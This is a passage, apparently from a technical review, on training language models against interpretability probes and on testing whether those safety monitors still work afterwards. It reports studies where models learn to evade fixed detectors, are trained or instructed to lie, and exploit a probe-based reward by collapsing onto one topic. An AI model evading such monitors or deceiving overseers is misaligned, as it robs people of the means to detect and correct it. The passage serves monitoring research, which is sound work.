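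The changes to ordinary text were small. The trained model made 63.4 checkable claims per answer against the original's 63.6, so it hadn't cut errors by saying less. Gemini rated its answers better in 50.9% of 1,000 comparisons. MMLU fell from 69.2% to 67.2%, while nine other benchmarks stayed within about a point. The reward heads worked about as well on the trained model's states as on the original's. Gemini both labelled the training data and graded the result, which is a weakness, although the researchers audited its judgments by hand.

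Computing the reward with the heads cost about $3,800 for 300 training steps. Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini with web search instead would have cost $344,000.

### Filtering out padded reasoning

In *Drop the Act*, Parekh and Goyal (2026) used a frozen copy to discourage reasoning that continues after a model has settled on its answer. To label the training data, they stopped the original model after each step of its reasoning and made it answer. They labelled every step after the first correct answer as padding. They then trained a head to recognise those steps from the frozen copy's states.

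During reinforcement learning, an answer earns a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. The filter sets the reward to 0 when the head's average padding score reaches a threshold, and excludes that answer from the update. Suppose two of four sampled answers are correct. Ordinary training subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the standard deviation, so the correct answers get weights of +1 and the wrong ones −1. If the filter removes one correct answer for padding, the other correct answer gets +1.73, the wrong ones −0.58 and the padded one 0. Training therefore reinforces the concise correct answer more strongly, without pushing directly against the padded one.

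The table compares training with and without the filter. The padding figure is the share of answers that were flagged, except for tool use, where it is the average share of an answer's planning blocks that were flagged. The last column shows how often a judge model without access to the head's scores rated the unfiltered model's reasoning as more padded.

| Task | Flagged as padding | Accuracy | Unfiltered judged more padded |
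|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | 0.6% → 0.0% | 77.8% → 83.0% | 71% |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 26.7% → 7.6% | 21.4% → 18.3% | 57% |
| Tool use | 52.7% → 46.8% | 52.9% → 55.9% | 72% |
| General knowledge (MMLU-Redux) | 1.6% → 0.8% | 62.4% → 62.4% | 58% |

The programming result is the strongest evidence that padding fell. The paper's headline 100% reduction on school maths was a drop from three flagged answers out of 500 to none. On programming, a second blind judge, GPT-4.1, rated 73% of the filtered model's answers free of padding, up from 49%. Penalising length alone made the reasoning shorter but raised the share of answers flagged to 37.4%.

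The accuracy claim has weaker support. Parekh and Goyal report that the filter preserved or improved accuracy on all four tasks, but for programming they use the best score during training, which rose from 30% to 37%. At the end of training, the filtered model solved 24 of 131 problems and the unfiltered one solved 28. That difference could be due to chance, especially with only one training run for each, but it doesn't support an improvement.

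Parekh and Goyal also made new padding labels for the trained models' programming answers and found that the original head still ranked them perfectly (AUROC 1.000). This is evidence against evasion, though the score is oddly high for a head that reached 0.928 on held-out text from the original model. They say their use of a frozen copy departs from Goodfire's method, which they describe as reading the changing model. But Prasad and colleagues state that their reward heads read the original model during training, so the two designs are the same in this respect.

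### What training can still exploit

A frozen copy gives each text a fixed score, but the model being trained still generates the texts. If some kind of text gets a better score than it should, reinforcement learning will make it more common.

In *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck*, Wolf, Watts and colleagues (2026) saw a model settle on a narrow range of text under this kind of reward. They trained it to write programming puzzles of the right difficulty for a second model, the solver, which meant puzzles that the solver got right in one to three of eight attempts. Running the solver during training would have been slow, so they used a head on a frozen copy to predict which puzzles would meet this criterion.

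The share of useful puzzles rose from 10.1% to 20.0%. Wolf and colleagues measured this by running the solver on new puzzles, not by relying on the head, so the gain was real. But about 74% of the puzzles were now about sorting order, whereas the most common topic had made up 32% before. The head's labels recorded only difficulty, so its score did not reward variety.

They tried several remedies for the collapse onto one topic. Using two heads and rewarding the lower of their scores reduced the top topic's share to 69%, but the share of useful puzzles fell to 17.3%. With a larger solver, the same method reduced the top topic's share from 67% to 54% and the share of useful puzzles from 12.6% to 9.8%. A stronger KL penalty also increased variety but reduced usefulness. In a small test, training another head on puzzles that the first had wrongly scored as useful kept most of the gain without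 the collapse.

Training the base on a safety head's score also changes which errors remain. Suppose the base writes 100 harmful answers in every 1,000 and the head detects 90 of them. If training eliminates exactly those 90, the number of harmful answers falls by 90%, but the head detects none of the remaining ten, so it is useless as a monitor for that base. This can happen even if no hidden state changes.

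### The dispute over training on interpretability signals

This loss of a monitor is the main objection to the whole approach. In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) distinguishes a model's output from the method that produced it and from the techniques people use to analyse that method. He would train only on the output, because training on the analysis could teach a model to evade the tools overseers need to detect misbehaviour.

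Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, argued in February 2026 that it is reasonable to research how to use a model's internals in training. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* cites his post and agrees that more experiments are needed on both the benefits of such training and its risks to interpretability tools. It presents its own results as evidence against banning the practice outright.

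The two positions conflict less than they appear to, since a developer can study a method on small models without using it on a deployed one. They differ most on what the experiments could establish. The fixed-head runs clearly show what Mowshowitz fears, which is that models can learn to defeat a detector. The refitted heads and frozen copies avoided that failure, but only in models of at most 27 billion parameters and under limited training. Prasad and colleagues say that in their case the model could learn the behaviour more easily than it could evade the head, and that more optimisation might reverse this.

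Training on outputs alone isn't a complete protection either. In Wehner and Fritz's experiments, it reduced detection accuracy more than training on the heads' choices did. A model can also learn to produce text that only looks acceptable to whoever grades it.

One compromise is to keep some heads out of training, but a held-out head that is too similar to the training head would fail along with it. In the one-number example, a second head fitted on the original base would also have its boundary near 0, so the shift of −4 would defeat it too. Using different training data wouldn't help if it led to the same boundary. The overseer would need to refit the held-out head on the changed base or run it on a frozen copy of the original base.

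## Test what training changed in the base

Joint training can make the head detect more and change how the base writes. Either change could come from the detection loss or from the extra fine-tuning, so the developer first does control runs to separate these causes. The developer then measures the text the base generates, and finally tests the old and new heads on both the original and the jointly trained base.

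### Control runs

The simplest control is to repeat the adapter training without the head's loss, keeping the data, learning rate, number of steps and restraint the same. If this run lowers MMLU accuracy as much as joint training did, fine-tuning in general probably caused the drop.

This control is only informative when the restraint is a language-modelling loss. A KL penalty has no gradient until the base has drifted, so without the head's loss the adapter never changes. Adam, the usual optimiser, can also distort the comparison because it divides each gradient by its recent size. A language-modelling loss that made up 1% of the joint loss therefore produces full-sized steps when it trains the adapter alone. The control could then drift further than the joint run, so it helps to compare them at several points during training.

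Another control keeps the head's loss but shuffles the labels. Training the head still changes the base, but the labels no longer indicate which entities are invented. Suppose MMLU accuracy is 71% for the original model, 70% after training on text alone, 69% after joint training with shuffled labels and 66% with the real labels. If the effects add up, fine-tuning in general lowers accuracy by 1 point, an uninformative head lowers it by another, and learning to detect invented entities lowers it by the remaining 3.

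The base may drift more when trained on shuffled labels than on real ones, because the head's errors stay large for longer. With real labels, the errors shrink as the head learns. With equal numbers of shuffled positives and negatives, the head can do no better than predict 0.5 until the base starts to memorise examples. Greater drift in the shuffled run therefore wouldn't show that the real labels were harmless.

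The developer also has to decide which labels to shuffle together. If the model invents citations more often than dates, a head can score well by recognising citations. Shuffling labels separately within citations and within dates keeps each type's error rate and breaks only the link between an entity and its own label. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies this kind of shuffle to heads alone, among hidden states at the same position. Heads with the real labels beat those with shuffled labels by an average AUROC of 0.28 on one model and 0.26 on another, so they were using more than position.

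*Represented but misread* includes a training study of five matched runs, which all started from the same 7-billion-parameter base and used the same 20,000 conversations. The runs differed only in a small added set of judgements about whether a person or an AI wrote a text. Adding about 2,000 correctly labelled judgements of news texts improved the model's answers on newspaper and textbook passages but reversed them on chat messages. Heads that read the text itself changed little. Without matched runs, the reversal could have looked like a side effect of the 20,000 conversations.

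### Measure the text

The developer can start by measuring KL divergence on fixed text. The original base (q₀) and the trained base (q) process the same answers, and the developer averages the divergence between their next-token probabilities over all tokens. The answers should come from whichever model is first in the formula: the original for KL(q₀ ‖ q), the trained model for KL(q ‖ q₀). The per-token divergences in an answer then add up, on average, to the divergence between the two models' distributions over whole answers. Obeso and colleagues put the trained model first but used the original's answers, so their figures don't add up to either whole-answer divergence, though they can still rank adapters.

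An average can hide a large change in a few tokens. A mean divergence of 0.0046 per token could come from a slight drift everywhere or from a divergence of 4.6 on one token in a thousand, so the developer should also look at the largest values. Measuring on fixed text also misses anything that only the trained model writes. For example, the adapted model broke off its reference list and wrote that it couldn't find a study, but the original's answers may contain no such passage.

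In a blind preference comparison, a judge reads both models' answers to a prompt without knowing which model wrote which. The judge then sees them again in the opposite order, because judges can favour the answer they read first. A 50% win rate means only that the judge had no overall preference, and the trained model could still be better at code and worse at medical advice. A judge who can't check facts may also prefer a confident false answer to an honest admission of doubt, which would lower the win rate of a model that had become more truthful.

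Capability tests have definite right answers, but similar total scores can hide changes. If the original model answers 710 of 1,000 questions correctly and the trained model answers 712, the trained model may have missed 60 that the original got right and gotten 62 right that the original missed. Listing the questions whose results changed can reveal whether the losses are concentrated in one subject. Multiple-choice tests also involve little long-form writing, so refusals, instruction-following and other languages need separate tests.

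The last measurement is how often the model does what the head is meant to detect. The labels have to come from people or the original annotation pipeline, because the head's score may have changed along with the base. The developer should count all checkable claims as well as invented ones, since a model can reduce its invented claims by making fewer claims overall. In one of Obeso and colleagues' examples, a user asks for a treatment plan for mania after childbirth. The original Llama-3.3-70B gave doses for four drugs, and its lithium dose was too low. An adapted version gave safer but less detailed advice, naming drugs without doses.

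The share of entities that the model invents also affects how many of the head's alarms are correct. If 20% of entities are invented and the head has 70% recall at a 10% false-positive rate, about 64% of its alarms are correct. If the model improves and invents only 10%, about 44% are correct, even though the head ranks entities just as well as before.

### Compare heads and bases crosswise

The crosswise comparison tests three heads on the changed base against the original head on the original base. The original head was fitted before joint training, the co-trained head comes from the joint run, and the fresh head is fitted on the changed base. The original and fresh heads need the same labels, layer, design and training settings, so that any difference comes from the base.

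The developer needs one set of texts for joint training, another for fitting the original and fresh heads, and a third for testing. Joint training has already pushed apart the hidden states of its own training examples, so those examples are unusually easy to separate. A fresh head fitted on them might learn a rule that works poorly on new text.

The table shows four invented outcomes. In each, the original head has an AUROC of 0.87 on the original base and a threshold that gives 5% false alarms.

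| Outcome | Original head, changed base | Fresh head, changed base | Co-trained head, changed base | False alarms, original head and threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal moved | 0.66 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 14% |
| Signal weakened | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 9% |
| Signal easier to read | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 6% |
| Only the threshold shifted | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 21% |

If training moved the signal, the original head fails, but a new head trained on the changed base does as well as the original did before. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) found this pattern in a harder case, between two separate models with 70 and 160 million parameters. Transferred heads did poorly at recognising code and languages, and retraining them on the same features restored their performance.

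If a fresh head also does badly, the signal has weakened, at least for that kind of head at that layer. Joint training shouldn't often weaken the signal for the property it trains on, unless the adapter has overfitted. The developer is more likely to see a weakened signal with other heads on the same base, such as one for cyber misuse.

Joint training aims to make the signal easier to read. The control runs show whether training with the head caused any improvement. If a fresh head also reaches 0.93 on the base trained on text alone, the detection loss added nothing. If only the threshold has shifted, as it did for Bottman and Oblomkov's bluffing models, the developer just needs to set a new one.

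If the co-trained head beats the fresh one on the test set, the likely cause is that the fresh head was trained on less data or with different settings. For a linear head trained with cross-entropy, the best weights on a given dataset don't depend on where training starts, so a fresh head with the same data and enough steps should fit that data at least as well as the co-trained one.

In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) ran most of this comparison on eight models. He fitted heads to detect unsafe prompts on four bases, then applied them unchanged to two successors of each base, a chat model and a reasoning model trained on another model's written reasoning. The safe and unsafe prompts used the same alarming words, as in requests about killing a Python process and killing a person. The table gives AUROCs for two of the four bases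 and shows how far the direction from safe to unsafe prompts rotated between base and successor.

| Successor | Base's head on the base | Same head on the successor | Successor's own head | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, reasoning | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 | 35° |
| Llama-3.1-8B, chat | 0.908 | 0.925 | 0.948 | 24° |
| Qwen2.5-14B, reasoning | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 | 31° |
| Qwen2.5-14B, chat | 0.899 | 0.926 | 0.951 | 17° |

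Across all eight successors, the transferred heads' scores changed by between −0.011 and +0.027. Each successor's own head scored higher on that successor than the base's head did on the base, so the signal had become slightly easier to read. The threshold was less reliable. On a separate set of benign prompts that sounded harmful, the heads flagged 29% to 42% on the original bases and 38% to 68% on the reasoning models.

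Before applying a head to the changed base, it's worth checking that the head works on datasets it wasn't fitted on. Otherwise, a low score on that base may only reflect a weak head. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) made this check before applying fixed heads to fine-tuned models, and found AUROCs of 0.947 and 0.966 on held-out datasets.

How the hidden state is scaled also matters. Many heads first standardise each number in it by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Tsatsos kept the base's means and deviations, as a deployed head would. *Represented but misread* recalculated them for each model, which removes shifts and changes of scale and tests only the direction. If a head fails with the old values but works with the new ones, the developer can repair it without labels by using the new ones.

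### Use the same text, then each model's own

The crosswise comparison should begin by giving both models identical text, down to the tokens. If one model receives a plain prompt and the other receives it inside a chat template, the template could cause any difference in the results. But a deployed head processes text that the changed model generates, so the developer also has to collect and label new answers from both models to the same prompts.

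Comparing each model only on its own answers mixes two changes. In this invented example, each base has a head fitted on its own hidden states, and both bases process both sets of answers.

| Answers | Original base reads | Changed base reads |
|---|---|---|
| Original model's | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Changed model's | 0.80 | 0.85 |

The changed base scores 0.05 higher than the original at detecting inventions, whichever model wrote the answers. Both bases score 0.07 lower on the changed model's answers, perhaps because training removed the obvious inventions. These two effects nearly cancel, so a developer who compared only the original base on the original model's answers (0.87) with the changed base on the changed model's answers (0.85) would conclude that little had happened.

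### Similarity of the hidden states

Some measures compare hidden states without using labels. The most common is centred kernel alignment, or CKA, which tests whether texts that are similar in one base are also similar in the other. Let X hold the original base's hidden states for n texts, one row per text, and let Y hold the changed base's states for the same texts. After subtracting each column's mean,

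CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025), a survey, explains that CKA runs from 0 to 1 and stays the same if all the states rotate or grow by the same factor. Subtracting the means also makes it blind to a shift. CKA can therefore be exactly 1 when a rotation has broken the original head, or when a shift has carried every harmful example past its threshold.

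CKA also gives most weight to the directions in which the states vary most. Suppose topic varies with a standard deviation of 10 and the safety signal with a standard deviation of 1. If training erases the safety signal completely, CKA is still 0.99995. Conversely, if two directions vary equally and training triples the scale of one, CKA drops to 0.78, although a refitted linear head could recover everything. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) lists unequal scaling among the known weaknesses of raw CKA, along with duplicated and redundant features.

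A small sample inflates CKA. For two unrelated sets of random states, where each state has 4,096 numbers, CKA on n texts is about 4,096 / (4,096 + n), which is 0.89 for 500 texts and 0.29 for 10,000. Real hidden states vary in fewer directions, so the bias is usually smaller, but a developer should still use a corrected version, such as the one in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024).

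The plain cosine between a text's old and new hidden states is simpler, but it tends to stay high. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) found that raw states were still highly aligned after substantial fine-tuning. The cosine also doesn't show whether the states all moved together or rearranged relative to one another. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) added a measure of how much the distances between entities change, and found that ordinary fine-tuning both moved and rearranged the entities.

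For heads, the natural measure is the angle between the weight vectors w₁ and w₂:

cos = (w₁·w₂) / (‖w₁‖ · ‖w₂‖)

Two heads trained on the same base can have a large angle between them. Wehner and Fritz trained ten heads on different samples of the same data, and the average cosine between them was 0.25, or about 76°. A developer should first measure the angle between heads trained on the original base, and count only a larger angle as a change in the base.

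Even a real rotation may not hurt the head's performance much. If the two classes form round clusters of equal size, a head at an angle θ to the best direction keeps cos θ of the separation between them. For the Llama reasoning model, a 35° rotation would lower the AUROC from 0.930 to about 0.89, close to the 0.897 that Tsatsos measured. Across his models, rotation didn't predict the change in AUROC. He also measured directions for 38 properties unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt begins with "How", and most rotated by comparable amounts in the reasoning models.

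Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, use a better version of the cosine. It weights each direction by how much the test data varies along it:

cos_Σ = w₁ᵀΣw₂ / √(w₁ᵀΣw₁ · w₂ᵀΣw₂)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states. Suppose the states have a variance of 100 along one axis and 0.01 along another, and the heads are (1, 3) and (1, −3). Their plain cosine is −0.8, which suggests that they nearly oppose each other. The weighted cosine is 0.998, because they differ only along an axis where the states hardly vary. The weighted cosine equals the correlation between the two heads' scores, so a developer can calculate it by scoring the same texts with both.

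Ying and colleagues trained heads on different kinds of true and false statements and tested each head on the other kinds. The weighted cosine explained 98% of the variation in AUROC, compared with 56% for the plain cosine. The researchers compared heads within one model, so a developer comparing an original head with a fresh one should run both on the changed base.

None of these measures shows which layers changed the text. *Represented but misread* investigates this with model stitching, which joins the lower layers of one version of a model to the upper layers of another. In two models, the weights responsible for the change in authorship answers were in the early layers. With an adapter, the same test only requires switching the adapter off in some layers.

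### Sample size and new kinds of text

With 100 positive and 100 negative test examples, an AUROC of 0.87 has a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.05, wider than the gain from Obeso and colleagues' adapters. With 1,000 of each, the interval is about ±0.016.

Testing both bases on the same examples gives a more precise comparison. The developer draws test prompts at random with replacement, calculates both AUROCs, and records the difference. After 1,000 draws, the middle 95% of the differences form a 95% confidence interval for the difference. Each draw should keep all of a prompt's entities together, because entities in the same answer tend to be right or wrong together. Using the same questions for both models also helps with capability tests. In the example with 60 losses and 62 gains, the standard error of the difference is 1.1 points, compared with 2.0 with separate sets of questions.

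Preference comparisons need a lot of data to detect a small drop in win rate. With 750 simple wins and losses, the 95% interval around a 50% win rate is ±3.6 points. A developer needs about 4,900 comparisons to detect a true drop of 2 points four times out of five.

Resampling prompts doesn't account for differences between training runs, so each condition, including the controls, needs several runs with different random seeds. Cross-validation has a related problem, because its training sets overlap. Tsatsos held out each of eight groups of prompts in turn, so any two of the eight heads shared six of their seven training groups. He warns that this makes his intervals on those prompts too narrow, and he relies more on agreement between models and on a second dataset.

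Testing on a second dataset can also reveal damage that the first one misses. Ying and colleagues found that heads trained on other kinds of falsehood detected sycophantic lies, where a model changes its answer to please the user, with an AUROC of 0.74 in the pretrained Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. This fell to 0.59 and 0.62 in the chat versions. A head trained directly on sycophantic lies still worked almost perfectly in the 70-billion-parameter chat model, so a test on familiar text alone would have missed the change. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* reports a milder case, in which fresh heads on one Mistral model lost little on familiar data but fell from 0.97 to 0.91 on answers to the fine-tuning prompts.

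Thresholds transfer even worse than rankings. Tsatsos set a threshold to catch 90% of the unsafe prompts in his training set. On the second dataset, it caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts, even though the base was the same.

### Why a good fresh head is not enough

If a fresh head works on the changed base, labels are enough to find the signal there. The deployed head may still fail on the same hidden states because its weights are older and its threshold is fixed. In the clearest example, bases changed by score-guided training evaded fixed heads, but fresh heads worked as well on them as on the original bases.

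A fresh head may also score well by learning something other than the original signal. Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They gave each word a fixed random label, which a head can learn only by memorising, and subtracted the head's accuracy on those labels from its accuracy on the real task. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that this task is a strange comparison for language because the best model for it is a pure memoriser. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on the random labels fell sharply when the underlying model was random, so this accuracy doesn't depend on the head alone.

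That dependence is useful for comparing two bases. If joint training raises accuracy on both the real and the random labels, the hidden states may just have become easier to fit to any labels. A rise on the real labels alone is better evidence that the safety signal became clearer.

For the original head, the developer can use a different control, which is a set of heads with random directions. Some of these will score above 0.5 by luck. If the original head's AUROC falls to 0.66 on the changed base and random directions often reach 0.65, the 0.66 is weak evidence of a surviving signal. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) uses both random directions and random labels as controls. It measures each result against the spread of its own control, because the two controls differ more in spread than in average.

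To find out whether the deployed head works, the developer has to test it on answers the changed model writes, with the same threshold, numerical precision and adapter setting (on or off) as in deployment.

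## Test whether the head still reports the intended property

A head can score well by reporting a state that the base computes and uses while writing, or by classifying the text as a separate model would. A head on a frozen base can use only what the base already computes. In joint training, the detection loss also trains the base to compute the label, so high accuracy may come from a new classifier inside the base that doesn't affect which words the base writes.

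As with private weights, the difference hardly matters for harmful content or invented citations, but it does matter for dishonesty and intent, because the same sentence can be a lie or a mistake. If a model writes that a bridge opened in 1932 when it opened in 1937, the model may have learned the wrong date, or it may have learned the right date and written a different one.

Suppose a training set has 1,000 honest true statements, 950 lies and 50 honest mistakes, and only the lies are labeled positive. A classifier that detects false statements gets 97.5% of the set right. Joint training could reach that accuracy by training the base to distinguish true statements from false ones, and the head would then flag the model as lying whenever it made an honest mistake.

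Freezing the base doesn't rule out this kind of error, because the base may already compute several things that accompany dishonesty. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Sachin Kumar (2026) fitted linear heads to Gemma 3 models that had answered questions under system prompts asking for either honest or deliberately false answers. Answers were labeled by prompt, so 29% to 41% of the "deceptive" examples may have been correct answers. On the 27-billion-parameter model, the head's AUROC was 1.000 for the "deceptive" examples where the model had lied and 0.998 for those where it hadn't. The head was detecting the prompt condition, which could include an intention to deceive or just be the wording of the instruction. On MASK, where the model contradicts its own earlier answer, the same head's AUROC was 0.147, so it mostly ranked honest answers as more deceptive than dishonest ones.

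### Labels that fit two properties

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, gives a formula for how often prompt-based labels match actual lying:

agreement = ½ · [(1 − d_honest) + d_deceptive]

where each d is the share of answers that are lies under that prompt. If Kumar's models never lied under the honest prompt, the labels matched the behaviour in roughly 80% to 86% of cases. Agreement of 100% is worse in one respect, because the data then contain no example that could show which property the head learned.

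Jayabahu built a game in which this happens by design. The system prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the user claims to be an ally or a rival. The model should tell an ally the true bit and a rival the opposite. It answers with one of two letters whose meanings change on every trial, so a head can't succeed by predicting the letter.

On ally trials, the true bit and the answer the game prescribes are always the same. A head fitted on those trials to detect the truth is therefore identical to one fitted to detect the prescribed answer. On rival trials the two labels are opposites. Suppose two rival trials with a true bit of 1 score 0.2 and 0.4, and two with a true bit of 0 score 0.3 and 0.9. Only one of the four pairs is in the right order for the truth, so the AUROC is 0.25. For the prescribed answer, the labels swap and the other three pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75.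 The two figures always add up to 1:

AUROC(prescribed answer) = 1 − AUROC(truth)

Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B by reinforcement learning until it gave rivals a false answer every time. At the final layer, heads fitted on ally trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the truth on rival trials. Heads fitted on both kinds of trial reached 1.000 on the same hidden states, so the true bit was still recoverable, although an overseer who saw only the first result might conclude that the model had learned to hide it. The heads fitted on both kinds had twice as many training examples as well as more informative ones. Jayabahu didn't run a comparison with equal amounts of data, so the result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from separating the two labels.

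The ambiguous labels don't determine which property the head follows. Two other models learned to give rivals the same answer regardless of the bit. Heads fitted on those models' ally trials predicted the truth on rival trials with AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969.

Ambiguous labels can also mislead a developer who fits a new head after every change. Jayabahu gave one unchanged Llama-3.1-8B model 15 instructions for deceiving rivals. A head fitted on ally trials under one instruction had AUROCs between 0.875 and 1.000 on rival trials under the other 14. Refitting the head for each instruction widened the range to 0.080–1.000. In the most extreme case, the old and refitted heads both classified held-out ally trials perfectly, but on the same rival trials the old head had an AUROC of 0.986 and the refitted head 0.080.

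In joint training, the gradient (p − y) · w depends on the intended property only through the label y. If the data contain only honest answers, y is the same for "what is true" and "what the model is supposed to say", so training could make either one easier to read. Validation on more honest answers can't reveal which. The training set needs cases where the two properties differ, such as lies alongside honest mistakes. A developer who has never caught the model lying may not have such cases, and Jayabahu offers no way to do without them.

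The game is also easier than real monitoring because the prompt states the bit, so the head may be reading a retained copy of it. In a harder version, the model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities. A head fitted on both kinds of trial stayed at chance through layer 16 of Gemma and reached 1.000 in deeper layers, whereas the stated bit was readable by layer 4. This delay suggests the head was reading a computed result, but none of the models Jayabahu tested on this version deceived reliably.

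### Control labels when the base can move

A co-trained head might also have memorised its training examples. The random-label check from *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* measures how easily a head can do this. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as accuracy on the real labels minus accuracy on the random ones. They measured it for heads fitted to ELMo, an older language model, to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech.

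| Head | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The larger network gained 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 on the random one. Its high accuracy is therefore weaker evidence of what ELMo had computed. Using a smaller hidden layer or fewer training examples helped, but dropout, a common way to limit overfitting, didn't help reliably.

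A linear head is usually the safe choice by this measure, but only if the base is frozen. A rank-16 adapter on one 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 32 times as many trainable weights as the head, and developers typically adapt dozens of matrices. The adapted base can do the memorising and encode the result in a form that a linear head can use.

To measure this, a developer can give every name and date a fixed random label, train the adapter and head with the usual settings, and test them on new sentences that contain the same names and dates. Suppose a linear head on the frozen base gets 80% on the real labels and 60% on the random ones, while joint training gets 88% and 84%. Selectivity, the difference between the two accuracies, falls from 20 points to 4. The co-trained head may still have learned the real task, since the control measures only what it could have memorised. Testing it on names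 that never appeared in training helps show whether it did, because memorised labels don't apply to new names.

However, high selectivity doesn't show that the head reports the base's state. A base that learned a general method for checking facts would do well on unseen names and badly on random labels, but its head would still be judging the facts rather than reporting the base's state.

### Remove the direction, or add it

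Interventions test whether the base uses what the head reads. The developer changes the hidden state along the head's weight vector while the base is running, then checks whether its behaviour changes. There are two versions:

add: h′ = h + α·w

remove: h′ = h − (w·h / ‖w‖²) · w

With the earlier w = (2, −1) and h = (1.5, 0.5), w·h is 2.5 and ‖w‖² is 5. Removing the component of h along w subtracts (1, −0.5) and leaves h′ = (0.5, 1), so w·h′ is zero.

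Adding a multiple of the head's direction w to the base's state tests whether a push along w can change behaviour. Removing w from the state is a stricter test, because it shows whether the behaviour depends on w. Suppose the base lies whenever the first number in its state is positive. The second number tracks formal tone, and the lies in the training data happened to be formal, so the fitted head is w = (1, 3). For the state (2, 1), adding −3w gives (−1, −8), and the base stops lying. Removing the state's component along w gives (1.5, −0.5). This eliminates the head's signal, but the first number is still positive, so the base still lies. A developer who ran only the first test would have wrongly concluded that the lying depends on w.

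In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) ran removal tests on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct after telling it to give false answers about factual statements. An established truth direction at layer 20 separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98. Removing the whole direction flipped 18.1% of the model's True/False answers.

They then looked for the parts of the direction that were responsible. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a hidden state into many features, only a few of which are active at once. This produced 16,384 features, and they removed 16 at a time, choosing them in different ways.

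| Features removed | Answers flipped | Change in the head's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Contribute most to the head's score when active | 17.6% | 40% |
| Aligned with the head and influential on the answer | 12.1% | 5% |
| Most closely aligned with the head | 6.1% | 16% |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.2% |

The features most closely aligned with the head moved its reading three times as much as those in the second row, but flipped half as many answers. A developer therefore can't tell from w alone what the base uses. The features in the first row were chosen using both information from the head and how strongly each feature fires.

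Removing the features didn't make the model honest. In a run on 800 statements, 86 answers changed from True to False and only 4 changed the other way, and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The direction had been pushing answers toward True. Every output was still a valid True or False, so the changes weren't caused by a broken model. The experiment covers only one model, one layer and lies the model was instructed to tell.

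A good readout can also have little influence on behaviour. In a Gemma model trained to deceive rivals, Jayabahu added the direction that had recovered the truth perfectly, and at most 2 of 1,000 answers became truthful. In a version that deceived because of its instructions, adding the same direction moved the share of truthful answers between 37% and 52% on rival trials with a true bit of 1. The direction fitted on ally trials was a worse detector but moved that share between 16% and 93%. Adding the same vector on every trial may just bias the model toward answering 1, so even the larger effect doesn't prove that the model was using the truth.

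If removal has no effect, the base may still have been using the signal. Later layers can recover the same information from earlier tokens through attention, or from a second copy stored along another direction. In one of Jayabahu's experiments, the bit could still be decoded after the removal, so finding no difference between models was uninformative. A developer can check for this recovery by fitting a new head at a later layer while the direction is removed. If that head still works, the next step is to remove the signal at every layer and token position. Removing random directions of the same size shows how much of any effect comes from simply disturbing the base.

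A useful test of joint training compares the original head on the original base with the co-trained head on the changed base. Suppose removing the original head's direction flips 18% of answers, removing the co-trained head's direction flips 2%, and removing random directions flips 1% in both bases. If the co-trained head also has the higher AUROC and the developer has ruled out repair, joint training has probably built a classifier that the base doesn't use when it generates text.

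A strong KL penalty makes this outcome more likely, because it mostly limits joint training to changes that don't affect the text. So if the head is meant to detect dishonesty, the extra accuracy may come from judging.

### What joint training did to concept scores

Image classifiers provide an older and more direct comparison of training methods. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained networks that first predict concepts a person would recognise, such as wing colour, and then use only those predictions to name the species of bird. With g for the part that predicts concepts c from an image x, and f for the part that predicts the answer y from concepts, they compared three methods:

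- Independent training fits g to the concept labels and f to the true concepts.
- Sequential training fits g first, freezes it, and fits f to g's predictions.
- Joint training fits both at once by minimising L(f(g(x)), y) + λ · L(g(x), c).

| Training | Concept errors | Species errors |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 3.4% | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 3.4% | 24.3% |
| Joint | 3.1% | 19.9% |
| Species only, linear heads fitted afterwards | 9.3% | 17.5% |

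By these figures, joint training gives the most accurate concepts. The design also allows a causal test, in which a person replaces a predicted concept with the true one. On knee x-rays graded for arthritis, correcting two concepts typically cut the error in the grade from above 0.4 to about 0.3. But in a joint model with a small concept weight (λ = 0.01), correcting the concepts slightly increased the error, because the second part of the network had come to rely on something in the scores other than the concepts.

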